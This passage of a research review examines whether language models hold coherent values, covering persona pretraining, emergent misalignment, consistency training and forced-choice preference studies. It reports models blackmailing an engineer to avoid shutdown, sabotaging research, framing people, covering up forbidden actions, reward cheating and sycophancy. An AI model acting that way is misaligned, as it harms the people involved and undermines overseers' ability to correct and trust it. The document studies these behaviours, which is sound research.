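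They wrote a constitution for this persona. Another model then read about 10% of the documents in the corpus, stopping at a random point in each to insert a short first-person comment on what the constitution implied about the text so far. The documents still disagreed. In the example of the nurse's lie, this is like adding a fourth author who comments on the other three and always applies the same principles.

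The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models with the comments included throughout pretraining, only near the end, or not at all. All the models then went through the same SFT on replies written in the persona's voice. When choosing between actions in moral dilemmas, the models trained on the comments from the start gave the highest priority to truthfulness and justice. All the others favoured learning and creativity, including those trained on the same comments late. The early models also chose risky actions less often, with a gap over the late models of about 4 percentage points in a smaller version of the experiment and 19 in the larger one. Late comments were enough to make models resist attempts to get them to help with harmful requests.

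This may not contradict the finding that SFT establishes a model's values, because the two studies measured different things. Bhatia and colleagues measured whether answers supported or opposed something, such as immigration, while Minder and colleagues measured which of two values prevailed when they conflicted. SFT may change a position on one topic more easily than it changes priorities that affect many topics. If so, late training is least able to resolve the contradictions that matter most for coherence. The models in both studies were small, so developers with far more post-training data may do better.

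The experiment shows that a persona present from the start has more influence than one introduced late. This is compatible with other accounts of how the Assistant forms, so it doesn't establish that ordinary assistants are patchworks. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefits shrank when the post-training replies did not match the persona. So a coherent author in the corpus is not enough, because post-training still has to connect the Assistant to that author.

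### Traits that come together

Training that changes one of the Assistant's traits often changes others too, which we wouldn't expect if the Assistant were assembled from unrelated fragments. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) produced it by training models on risky financial advice, after which the models showed harmful tendencies that the training examples had not covered. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) titled a talk on the subject *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*.

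This suggests that the traits are linked inside the model, as the persona selection model predicts. Someone who knowingly gives ruinous financial advice is probably callous in other ways too, so a network that learns to write such advice may infer a callous author. An observer who knew about the advice could then predict some of the other misconduct, which is a step towards coherence even though the values are bad.

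*Story Imprinting* (2026) complicates this explanation by showing that a model can also learn links between traits that have no obvious connection. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, none involving AIs, in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes insulting, and the helper responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful. Afterwards, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone. It never did so when the user stayed polite.

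The Assistant also picked up preferences that no character had stated. In another set of stories, the helper gave good advice, but its body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets. A model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

Some characters influenced the Assistant more than others. When helpful characters responded to a certain phrase by talking about bees, and dismissive characters responded by talking about crows, the Assistant mostly learned to talk about bees. Instructing it to be unhelpful made it more likely to adopt the habits of unhelpful characters. In other stories, the characters differed only in the prestige of the university they had attended. The Assistant adopted more of the habits of characters from prestigious universities, and in one experiment more of their moral beliefs, although their education played no part in the plot.

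According to *Story Imprinting*, the influence of purely human characters may conflict with the persona selection model. A defender of that model could reply that the stories change what the network expects of helpful characters in general, including the Assistant. Either way, the results weaken the inference from linked traits to coherent values. Helpfulness became linked to bees because both appeared in the same characters, though no moral reason connects them. The effect of the universities is more troubling, since where someone studied is no reason to adopt their moral views. A network that learns values this way can end up with a character whose traits predict one another but whose moral opinions follow no standard.

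### Teaching the reasons

Developers might do better by training a model on the standard itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional tests where the models worked on their own with software tools, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

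Nearly all of those models' safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that, in the unfamiliar setting, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs from its corpus. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. An AI's name is morally irrelevant, so by the criterion in the second section this is evidence of fragmented values.

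The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios resembling the tests, in which the AI always declined to misbehave. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new responses in which the AI also explained its decision in terms of its ethics and values. Training on the best of these reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

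In a very different dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution. The AI has no decision of its own to make. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

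This is some of the best evidence against the fourth premise. The model learned to tell other people why they shouldn't break rules for a good cause, and then mostly avoided breaking them itself. The same values seem to have guided both its advice and its conduct. The evidence is indirect, though, because the tests measured how often the model misbehaved, not whether it weighed the same considerations in the same way each time. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work and can't rule out failures that their tests don't cover.

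Training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning. But models, even the later Claude Opus 4.5, still answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". The network had apparently learned what Claude's values were without fully adopting them as the values of the character answering the question.

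Other developers have similarly combined documents and conversations. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing its intended traits, then on conversations that displayed them. It found that the conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike those in training. According to Anthropic's summary, *Model Spec Midtraining* shows that a model generalises better from alignment training if it has first learned the document that specifies its behaviour.

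More recent experience with deployed models is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic, as Kutasov and colleagues do, and was writing seven months after them. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that most of what they tried first did not carry over. But their best results came from a few test scenarios, while Lindsey's judgement is based on a wider range of behaviour.

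### Training a model to agree with itself

Another approach is to reward consistency directly, without specifying any values. Africa and Mani tested seven methods that train a model to give similar answers across repeated attempts, formats or versions of a prompt. In most of them, the model generates its own training examples. For instance, it might answer a question three times and then train on the answer it assigns the highest probability.

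They applied the methods to small and medium-sized models that they had deliberately given one of four faults. The table shows how often consistency training reduced each fault, counting all seven methods together.

| Fault | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Cheating to earn rewards | 63% |
| Relying on irrelevant cues in restaurant reviews | 50% |
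| Confirming users' wrong answers | 25% |

Consistency training usually made one form of sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani had trained models to confirm correct answers to arithmetic problems, and the models went on to confirm incorrect ones too, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. They think consistency training strengthened this sycophancy but weakened cheating because it teaches a model to repeat its most consistent behaviour. The sycophantic answers followed one pattern of validation and praise, whereas the cheating took many forms.

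Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to. In practice, the scores were barely correlated with the faults. Training on a single unselected answer to each question also reduced cheating, by 7.1 percentage points on average, and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from retraining a model on its own typical output, while selecting and revising answers contributed to the increase in sycophancy.

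The faults were artificial, and the models had them before consistency training began. The same methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 percentage points in base Llama models, but had almost no net effect on it in versions that had already been through ordinary post-training. Earlier work had found that consistency training reinforced good behaviour in models that were not sycophantic. Developers would therefore do better to correct a stable fault before they train for consistency.

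Some of these methods would also fail to correct the flatterer from the second section, who agrees with whoever is speaking. He already gives Author A the same answer about the nurse in every format, so training him to agree with himself across repeated attempts would only make him more consistent in his flattery. One of the seven methods addresses the problem more directly. It pairs a plain question with a version that includes the user's opinion, and trains the model to answer the second as it answered the first. Even this increased sycophancy in most runs, because the models' answers to the plain questions were often sycophantic already. Applied to the nurse's lie, the method could make an assistant give A and B the same verdict, but it would be the verdict the assistant already tended to give when nobody had stated an opinion.

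## Whether forced choices reveal a consistent set of preferences

Researchers can look for consistent values in a trained model by giving it thousands of forced choices, in which it must pick one of two options, such as receiving a kayak or receiving a horse. They then check whether a single ranking of the options would account for its choices. Two teams did this with statements from the same collection and disagreed about whether the models have coherent values.

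### Turning choices into scores

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so a plain ranking can't describe their choices exactly. A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, allows for this by giving each option a range of utilities instead of one fixed score. The utility of option x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). At each choice, the respondent behaves as if it drew one utility for each option and took the option with the higher draw. The probability that it chooses x over y is then

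P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(0) is 1/2, so two options with the same mean are equally likely to win. Φ approaches 1 as the first mean rises further above the second.

Suppose a language model takes a kayak over $10 in 15 of 20 trials, and a horse over the kayak in 18 of 20. For simplicity, assume every variance is 1/2, so the square root of the sum of any two is 1. Since Φ(0.67) is about 0.75 and Φ(1.28) is about 0.90, the kayak's mean is 0.67 above that of the $10, and the horse's is 1.28 above the kayak's. The horse's mean is therefore 1.95 above that of the $10, which implies that the model will take the horse over the $10 about 97% of the time, a prediction researchers can check. If the model usually takes the $10 instead, its preferences are circular, and no set of means can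 match its usual choice in all three pairs.

### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 23 models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked about each pair they used 20 times, ten in each order. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they fitted the scores to only 8,965 of them, favouring pairs whose scores looked close and outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons. They then tested the scores on randomly chosen pairs they had held back.

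For comparison, they fitted the same kind of scores to a program that answers at random.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| How often it gives its more common answer to a pair | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Held-back choices that the scores predict | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Sets of three outcomes whose preferences form a circle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

All three measures improved with scale. Models that did better on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, were more decisive, had fewer circular preferences and made choices that fitted their preference scores more closely. In the largest models, preferences were circular in under 1% of the sets of three options. A probe could also predict the preference scores from the internal activity of large models, but barely from that of the smallest. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful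 sense", and reject the view that models only parrot biases in their training data.

The larger models' scores also resembled one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this comes from overlapping pretraining data. If so, corpora full of disagreement can still lead different models to similar rankings, which would weaken the case that contradictory training data prevents coherent values. But all the models they tested had been through post-training, and similar post-training could also explain the resemblance. The shared ranking is also not necessarily a good one. For example, GPT-4o's scores implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

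More recent models give similar results. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scores to seven models' choices about policies and about which kinds of people or animals to save. On average, the scores predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. However, the prospect of a favoured outcome did not make the models work any better.

### New pairs and new outcomes

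Ajayi and colleagues object that representations of this kind are easy to produce, citing the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's argument that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. The objection holds if a good fit is the only evidence. But the utility function that best fit random answers predicted held-back choices no better than chance, so the ease of fitting one does not explain GPT-4o's 92% accuracy.

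However, the held-back pairs contained the same 500 outcomes as the pairs used for fitting, and the fit provides no score for any other outcome. An observer can work out the score of a new outcome only if the model's preferences follow from features of the outcomes, so that a better version of an outcome gets a higher score.

Ajayi and colleagues test for this with seven versions of each statement, a set they call a ladder. The fourth step is the original statement, from the same collection of outcomes, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other six by varying one property, such as how deep a recession is. A badly ordered ladder would make a coherent model look incoherent, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 check each one. They kept a ladder if GPT-5.5 sorted its steps into the intended order, chose the better of two steps at least 95% of the time, and did not find strong evidence that the steps also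 differed in other ways. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

Each model chose 20 times between each step and each of the 30 comparison statements, for a total of about 420,000 choices. Each pairing of a ladder and a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, so there were 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. Ajayi and colleagues use "strict monotonicity" for the share of curves that pass.

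They give this curve as an example of a failure:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, **0.48**, 0.75, 0.90

The rise in win rate from 10% to 90% suggests that the model's preferences depend on the property. But the fifth step describes a better outcome than the fourth and wins slightly less often against the same rival. A dip this small could be due to chance, but a larger one would be harder to explain that way. Suppose the fourth step won 70% of its trials, the fifth won only 30%, and the model chose the fifth over the fourth when the two were paired. The model's preferences would then be circular, because it would prefer the fifth step to the fourth, the fourth to the rival, and the rival to the fifth.

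The researchers tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Curves that pass, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 models of every size, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Size had no consistent effect, since Mini beat Standard both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 60.0%. These results conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding of a rise with scale, though the two teams measured different things. Reasoning mattered less outside the GPT-5.4 family. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 76.0% to 80.1%, the highest score, and lowered GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

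### Whether the ladder test is too severe

A curve fails if it dips even once. If the 20 trials at each step were independent, a true rise from 50% to 55% between two steps would appear as a fall nearly a third of the time. But Ajayi and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer every time, so repeated trials should mostly agree, and chance probably explains fewer of the failures than it would if the trials were independent.

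They also used softer measures, and the models did much better on them:

- They fitted each curve with the closest one that never changes direction. On average, this accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates.
- In 77% of curves, the win rate had a statistically reliable tendency to rise.
- A simple formula used the step and the comparison statement to predict held-back choices. Given one trial that the ladder statement won and one that it lost, the formula rated the win as more likely about 92% of the time, against 66% when the researchers shuffled the steps.
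- When models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

The models clearly respond to improvements in an outcome, so strict monotonicity is too severe a test of whether they have any preferences. It is still a reasonable test of whether a slightly better option reliably does at least as well as a worse one, and on average 40% of curves failed it.

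The test is too lenient in another respect, because a flat curve passes, even one from a system that always picks the first option. A flat curve is sometimes right, since no improvement to a coffee mug should make it preferable to saving a child's life, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning but also the smallest share of curves with a reliable upward trend, at 58%. Reasoning lowered the share of such curves in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of reasoning's apparent benefit may come from models picking the same side at every step.

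The only base model in the study, GLM-4.5 before post-training, passed 10.1% of the time, which Ajayi and colleagues attribute in an appendix to a strong trend in the wrong direction. If they are right, post-training gave the model's preferences their direction, which is evidence against the fourth premise of the case for "no". But the comparison is imperfect because the researchers read the base model's answers from its token probabilities, where even a tiny dip would count as a failure.

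With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species, 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues think the models may be faithfully reproducing disagreements in their training data. If so, this would directly support the "no" answer, but the evidence is thin because only one of the 100 ladders was about religion, three were about personal freedom and four were about life and species. GPT-5.4 Mini also passed 86% of the time on global politics, even though writers disagree widely on that subject.

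### One ranking, several or none

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' moral choices follow a ranking of principles. They used short descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. Five models judged which of two wrongs was worse, without reasoning first. They did this for every pair in six sets of descriptions, in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, the model's choices followed one ranking more often than not. Only eight met the stricter standard of following the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair.

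Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues also saw order effects and interpreted them as indifference. GPT-4o, for instance, picked whichever option came first when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always took the money at $10,000 and always took the car at $1,000. Indifference explains a near-tie like this well, but it explains less well a case in which Grok's ranking of all seven principles almost reversed.

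Averaging can hide such instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models appeared to have one consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the mildest. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so averaging may have produced some of the consistency they report.

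Alternatively, a model may have several consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions, much like Lewis's fragments. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare 50 jokes, 50 US cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, and 50 people whom a runaway car might hit. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking with random errors. Chawla and colleagues attribute the multiple rankings to disagreement among the people who wrote the corpus and among those who rate replies.

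Their own results on factual questions make that explanation less convincing. They estimated that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 used the equivalent of nearly five rankings of cities by population. Writers don't have rival value systems about which city is bigger, so a mixture of rankings may reflect ignorance or several rough ways of guessing. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether their models used several rankings, and found that only 13 of their 60 sets fitted any such mixture. But their test was stricter, because it made no separate allowance for random answers.

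### Trade-offs about the model's own fate

The statements in these tests mostly describe events that don't affect the model. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) instead gave eight models a game with consequences for the model itself. The model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, and its stated goal was to get as many as it could. Picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. One version had no penalty and instead rewarded picking 2 with free time. The study ran each of the six versions 50 times at every level.

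A model that prefers to avoid the penalty should pick 3 less often as the penalty grows. Mikaelson and colleagues found meaningful coherence, either a smooth change or a clean switch, in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and version. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk of deletion up to level 4 and refused it from level 5. Claude Opus 4.1 refused it at any level above 0 but didn't respond this way to shutdown. Another 17 combinations showed a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none.

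The low count probably understates how coherent the models were. A model that always picks 3 may have no preference against being shut down, or may take the instruction to maximise points literally, and neither is incoherent. The classification also penalised small reversals, as the ladder test does. GPT-4o's rate of picking 3 ranged from 0% to 100% as the level of deletion changed, but the classification counted this as weak because the rate did not change steadily. The result is better evidence that most of these models lacked a consistent preference for their own survival than that they lacked consistent preferences in general.

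### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Preferences can also depend on how someone asks about them. Suppose one gamble offers an 80% chance of $10 and another offers a 25% chance of $32, so both are worth $8 on average. Someone who prefers the safer gamble should also demand at least as high a price to sell it as to sell the riskier one.

In a 2026 experiment, four recent models often broke this rule. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The experimenter used 28 pairs of gambles and asked three questions about each pair in separate conversations: which gamble the model preferred, its selling price for the safer one, and its selling price for the riskier one. Let p be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and q the probability that the safer gamble gets the higher price, with ties split evenly. The rate of inconsistency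 is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The first term is the probability that the model chooses the safer gamble but prices the riskier one higher, and the second is the probability of the reverse. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.35, the rate is 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59.

With the lowest reasoning settings, the models' choices between two gambles contradicted the prices they gave them 48.4% of the time on average. Random answers would do so 50% of the time, so this rate alone isn't evidence of a pattern. But random answers would split the contradictions evenly between the two directions, whereas the models chose the safer gamble and priced the riskier one higher 38.9% of the time and did the reverse only 9.5% of the time. With the highest reasoning settings, the total fell to 30.7%, but the imbalance remained, at 25.4% against 5.3%. The models made few such errors when one gamble was plainly better than the other.

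People can also choose one option but set a higher price on another. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described these preference reversals in 1971, and *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) credits David Grether and Charles Plott with making them widely known among economists in 1979. According to *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015), people give the size of the payoff more weight when they set a price than when they choose. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports a similar reversal for delayed payments, in which people tend to choose the sooner payment but put a higher value on the later one.

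In the human studies, individuals contradicted themselves, whereas each model answer came from a new conversation. The models may have learned to be inconsistent from human writing or from published accounts of these experiments, and the results don't show which. If they learned it from ordinary human choices, they copied an inconsistency that exists within individual people, so a corpus could pass on incoherent preferences even if its authors all agreed with one another.

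Prices can also be inconsistent with one another. The difference between what someone would pay for each of two items should equal the payment that would make her willing to swap one for the other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked models' estimates of these amounts and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. The models were estimating another person's preferences, so the inconsistency may reflect their skill with numbers more than their values.

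### Large differences and small ones

A model could do well on the 500 outcomes and badly on the ladders. Suppose it sorts the outcomes into ten bands of 50 and always prefers an outcome from a higher band, but has an arbitrary favourite in each pair from the same band. Two outcomes picked at random share a band about 10% of the time, and a fitted ranking would get about half of those pairs right. The ranking would therefore predict about 95% of the model's choices, and only about one set of three outcomes in 400 would form a circle. But whenever neighbouring steps of a ladder fell into the same band as a comparison statement, the model's choices between those steps and the statement would be arbitrary, so many curves would dip.

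Real models don't fit this description exactly. They nearly always pick the better of two steps when offered both, so they can distinguish them, but they don't reliably apply that difference when comparing each step with something else. Most of the other results also show stable broad orderings and unstable fine ones. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 moral rankings that Wasson and colleagues recovered, while violations of sanctity appeared anywhere from worst to mildest. The gambles that produced reversals were mostly close in average value. Grok's upended ranking and GPT-OSS's strong preference about the old woman are among the exceptions, so a large difference makes a model's choice more predictable but doesn't guarantee it.

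An observer who has seen many of a model's choices can be fairly confident that it will prefer a child's recovery to a coffee mug. The observer should be much less confident about how it will decide between two serious considerations of similar weight, such as kindness and honesty in the case of the nurse's lie.

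## Whether the same model expresses the same values in different settings

Most forced-choice tests present a model with a question outside any task. People usually ask a model to do a task, such as writing an article or advising a friend, and it makes choices along the way. If its values change with the task, even thousands of choices in one setting will be a poor guide to what it does in another.

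### Noise, artefacts and context

Suppose three models each label the nurse's lie "wrong" in 60% of trials. A researcher then separates the trials by setting and by whether "wrong" was the first or second answer option.

| Why the answers vary | Essay, "wrong" first | Essay, "wrong" second | Video script, "wrong" first | Video script, "wrong" second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
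| Artefact | 90% | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| Context | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

In the top row, the answers vary only because a program draws them at random from the model's probabilities. In the middle row, they vary with the order of the options, which is an artefact because the order has nothing to do with the lie. In the bottom row, they depend on the setting, so an observer who knows the setting can predict them well.

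Asking a model the identical question many times measures the noise in its answers. Changing the order, labels and wording within one setting measures the artefacts, and averaging over those changes cancels them out. If answers still differ between settings by more than the noise, the answers depend on context. A model may show all three kinds of variation at once.

Noise and artefacts can both be large in small models. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four models each question ten times. When the models chose between two actions that served different values, Mistral 7B changed its answer at least once on 0.4% of questions and Llama 3 8B on 29.3%. GLM-4 9B never changed its choice of action, but it varied its answers to every item on a six-point questionnaire, so a model's noise also depends on how many answers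 it can choose from. When Du and colleagues changed the order of the options, Llama 3 chose its usual action in only 44.6% of cases, because it tended to pick the second option. Relabelling the options had much less effect.

### The same choice in an article, a post, an essay or a vlog

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of context by giving five models the same choices in five settings. In one setting, the question stood alone. In the others, the model had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. A line before the options named the writing task, and a line after them told the model to reason within that task. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before it picked A or B. The study collected over 1.2 million choices and presented every pair of options in both orders.

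About half of the choices were between countries. The models compared 15 countries on four matters of taste, such as which has better "vibes" or cooler people, and on two matters of fact (which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy). Five models, six questions and ten pairs of settings gave 300 comparisons, and the models' choices differed significantly between settings in 37% of them. The share ranged from 25% for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Option order is unlikely to explain the differences, because the analysis used only the roughly 80% of choices that stayed the same when the order was reversed.

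Trhlik and colleagues then checked whether smaller changes had a similar effect on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| The setting | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The wording of the prompt | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The temperature, which controls how random the sampling is | 8 of 150 (5%) |

A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm about one time in 20, so the result for temperature is what we would expect if temperature had no effect. A few of the 22 differences between settings are probably false alarms too, but most of them can't be.

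All five models also shifted in the same direction, ranking countries of the Global South higher than usual when writing a vlog and lower than usual when asked the question on its own. On matters of taste, the gap between the average ranks of Northern and Southern countries changed by 1.9 places between settings, compared with 0.4 places on matters of fact. Asking the question on its own is therefore not a neutral baseline, although most earlier tests used it as one.

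In the other half of the study, Trhlik and colleagues used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit utility scores to choices among 50 outcomes, separately for each setting. The outcomes included deaths averted in various regions, sums of money, animals saved, nuclear war and the shutdown of the AI itself. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two settings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Large world events moved least, while human lives and animals moved most.

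The scores also imply exchange rates, such as how much money is worth as much as one life. With "no change" fixed at zero, the rate between two outcomes is the ratio of their scores. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure overstates the typical change because it compares the extremes of five estimates, which would differ from sampling error alone. Between two settings, the rate typically changed by a factor of 1.55. The rates for some pairs changed far more, probably because one outcome scored close to zero, which makes the ratio unstable.

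A few changes involve values that safety researchers worry about. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other three settings.

### Whether the model is speaking for its user

A model that writes a vlogger's script may be expressing the vlogger's values, not its own, just as a speechwriter can work for two rival politicians without changing her own values. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. If only the guess changes, one stable value, such as helping clients say what they want, could explain all the variation, and a client's tastes are a legitimate reason to write a different script.

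This explanation works best for matters of taste, where the script only has to get the vlogger's opinion right. It works less well for life expectancy and democracy, because a vlogger presumably wants the correct country as much as a journalist does, yet 31% of comparisons between settings still differed significantly on these topics. The prompts also didn't describe any particular user, so the models, unlike a speechwriter who knows her client, had to rely on whatever they had learned about people who make vlogs.

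It matters what depends on the choices about lives, and in this study only a piece of writing did. A school essay can defend almost any ranking of outcomes, so Claude's essays about self-modification may not express its own preferences. The same shift would be more worrying if it appeared while a model was both spending a charity's money and drafting a post about it.

One way to find out would be to let the model choose within the vlog script and then ask, in the same conversation, what it would choose itself. If its own choice stayed the same after every kind of writing task, it was probably expressing the user's preferences in the script. If its own choice changed with the task, the speechwriter comparison would fail. Trhlik and colleagues did not run this test, so their results show that the expressed preferences depend on context, but not whose preferences they are.

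### Ratings, choices and answers in the model's own words

The method of asking can matter as well as the task. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, took 5,144 situations, mostly moral and practical dilemmas, and used each of them in four ways:

- The model rated each suggested response by itself.
- It chose between two suggested responses, in both orders.
- It wrote its own response without seeing any suggestions.
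- It chose between its own response and each of the suggested ones.

The study covered 35 versions of open-weight models, 15 of them base models, but only 17 versions gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. In all 17, the model tended to choose the response it had rated higher. The median result was equivalent to doing so 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. Ten versions also passed stricter checks, such as whether the effect appeared reliably in several collections of situations. The ratings therefore predict choices but leave many unexplained.

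A model's preference for its own response was stronger. The median was 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always the suggested response) to +1 (always its own), where 0 meant that the choice changed with the order of the options. All 17 versions that qualified for this test favoured their own response. This may reflect continuity of values, but a model might also prefer its own response because it is longer, addresses more of the situation, or is written in the style to which the model assigns the highest probability. The order of the options also affected the choices of all 18 versions eligible for the test of order effects, by up to 16 percentage points.

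Chetvergov and colleagues also inferred how each model ranked ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. The rankings from ratings and from choices had a median correlation of 0.73. Rankings from the model's own writing had lower correlations, at 0.43 with ratings and 0.50 with choices. However, the researchers had to use other models as judges to identify values in the writing. Their main judge found no values in almost half of the responses, and different judges often disagreed about the same text, so the lower correlations may be due as much to the judges as to the models being tested.

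In one situation, GLM-4.7 rated a response about support and financial advice highest, but in pairwise choices a different response won all eight of its comparisons. When GLM-4.7 gave its own answer, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. These responses need not conflict, since a good friend might suggest all of them, but someone who saw only the ratings would have predicted the pairwise choices badly.

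The length of an answer also makes a difference. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) first had models choose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. The dataset lists the values behind each action, so the choices show which of 301 values the models tend to favor. They then asked the models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those the model considered most important, and measured how early each value appeared.

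The two rankings barely agreed. With ten arguments, their correlation was 0.12 for the post-trained Llama 3 8B and 0.16 for Qwen2 7B. It rose to 0.30 and 0.38 in their 70- and 72-billion-parameter versions. In one dilemma, a computer technician finds illegal content on a client's machine. Llama 3 8B consistently chose not to report it, which respects the client's privacy, but its longer answers often gave several arguments for reporting before mentioning privacy.

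Noise explains part of this. When Nair and Wang had the larger Qwen model write its arguments several times, the rankings from two attempts had a correlation of only 0.39. If repeating a measurement gives a correlation of r, its expected correlation with any other measurement is at most √r, which is about 0.62 here. The observed correlation of 0.38 is well below this limit, but the gap is smaller than it would be if the limit were 1. If the short answers are also noisy, the limit is even lower.

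Some values carry over from one format to another. Tim, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, ranked values by what models expressed in their replies to 43,960 questions, each of which set two values against each other. The rankings predicted which value a model would favor on questions not used to produce them, with 62.4% accuracy for o4-mini and 88.1% for Grok-4. Another AI system then held longer conversations with four models about 20 pairs of values, and the rankings predicted the results better than chance. The rankings had predicted strong preferences for these pairs, so the finding fits the pattern in the other studies that strong preferences persist across formats better than weak ones.

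### Whether values go together as they do in people

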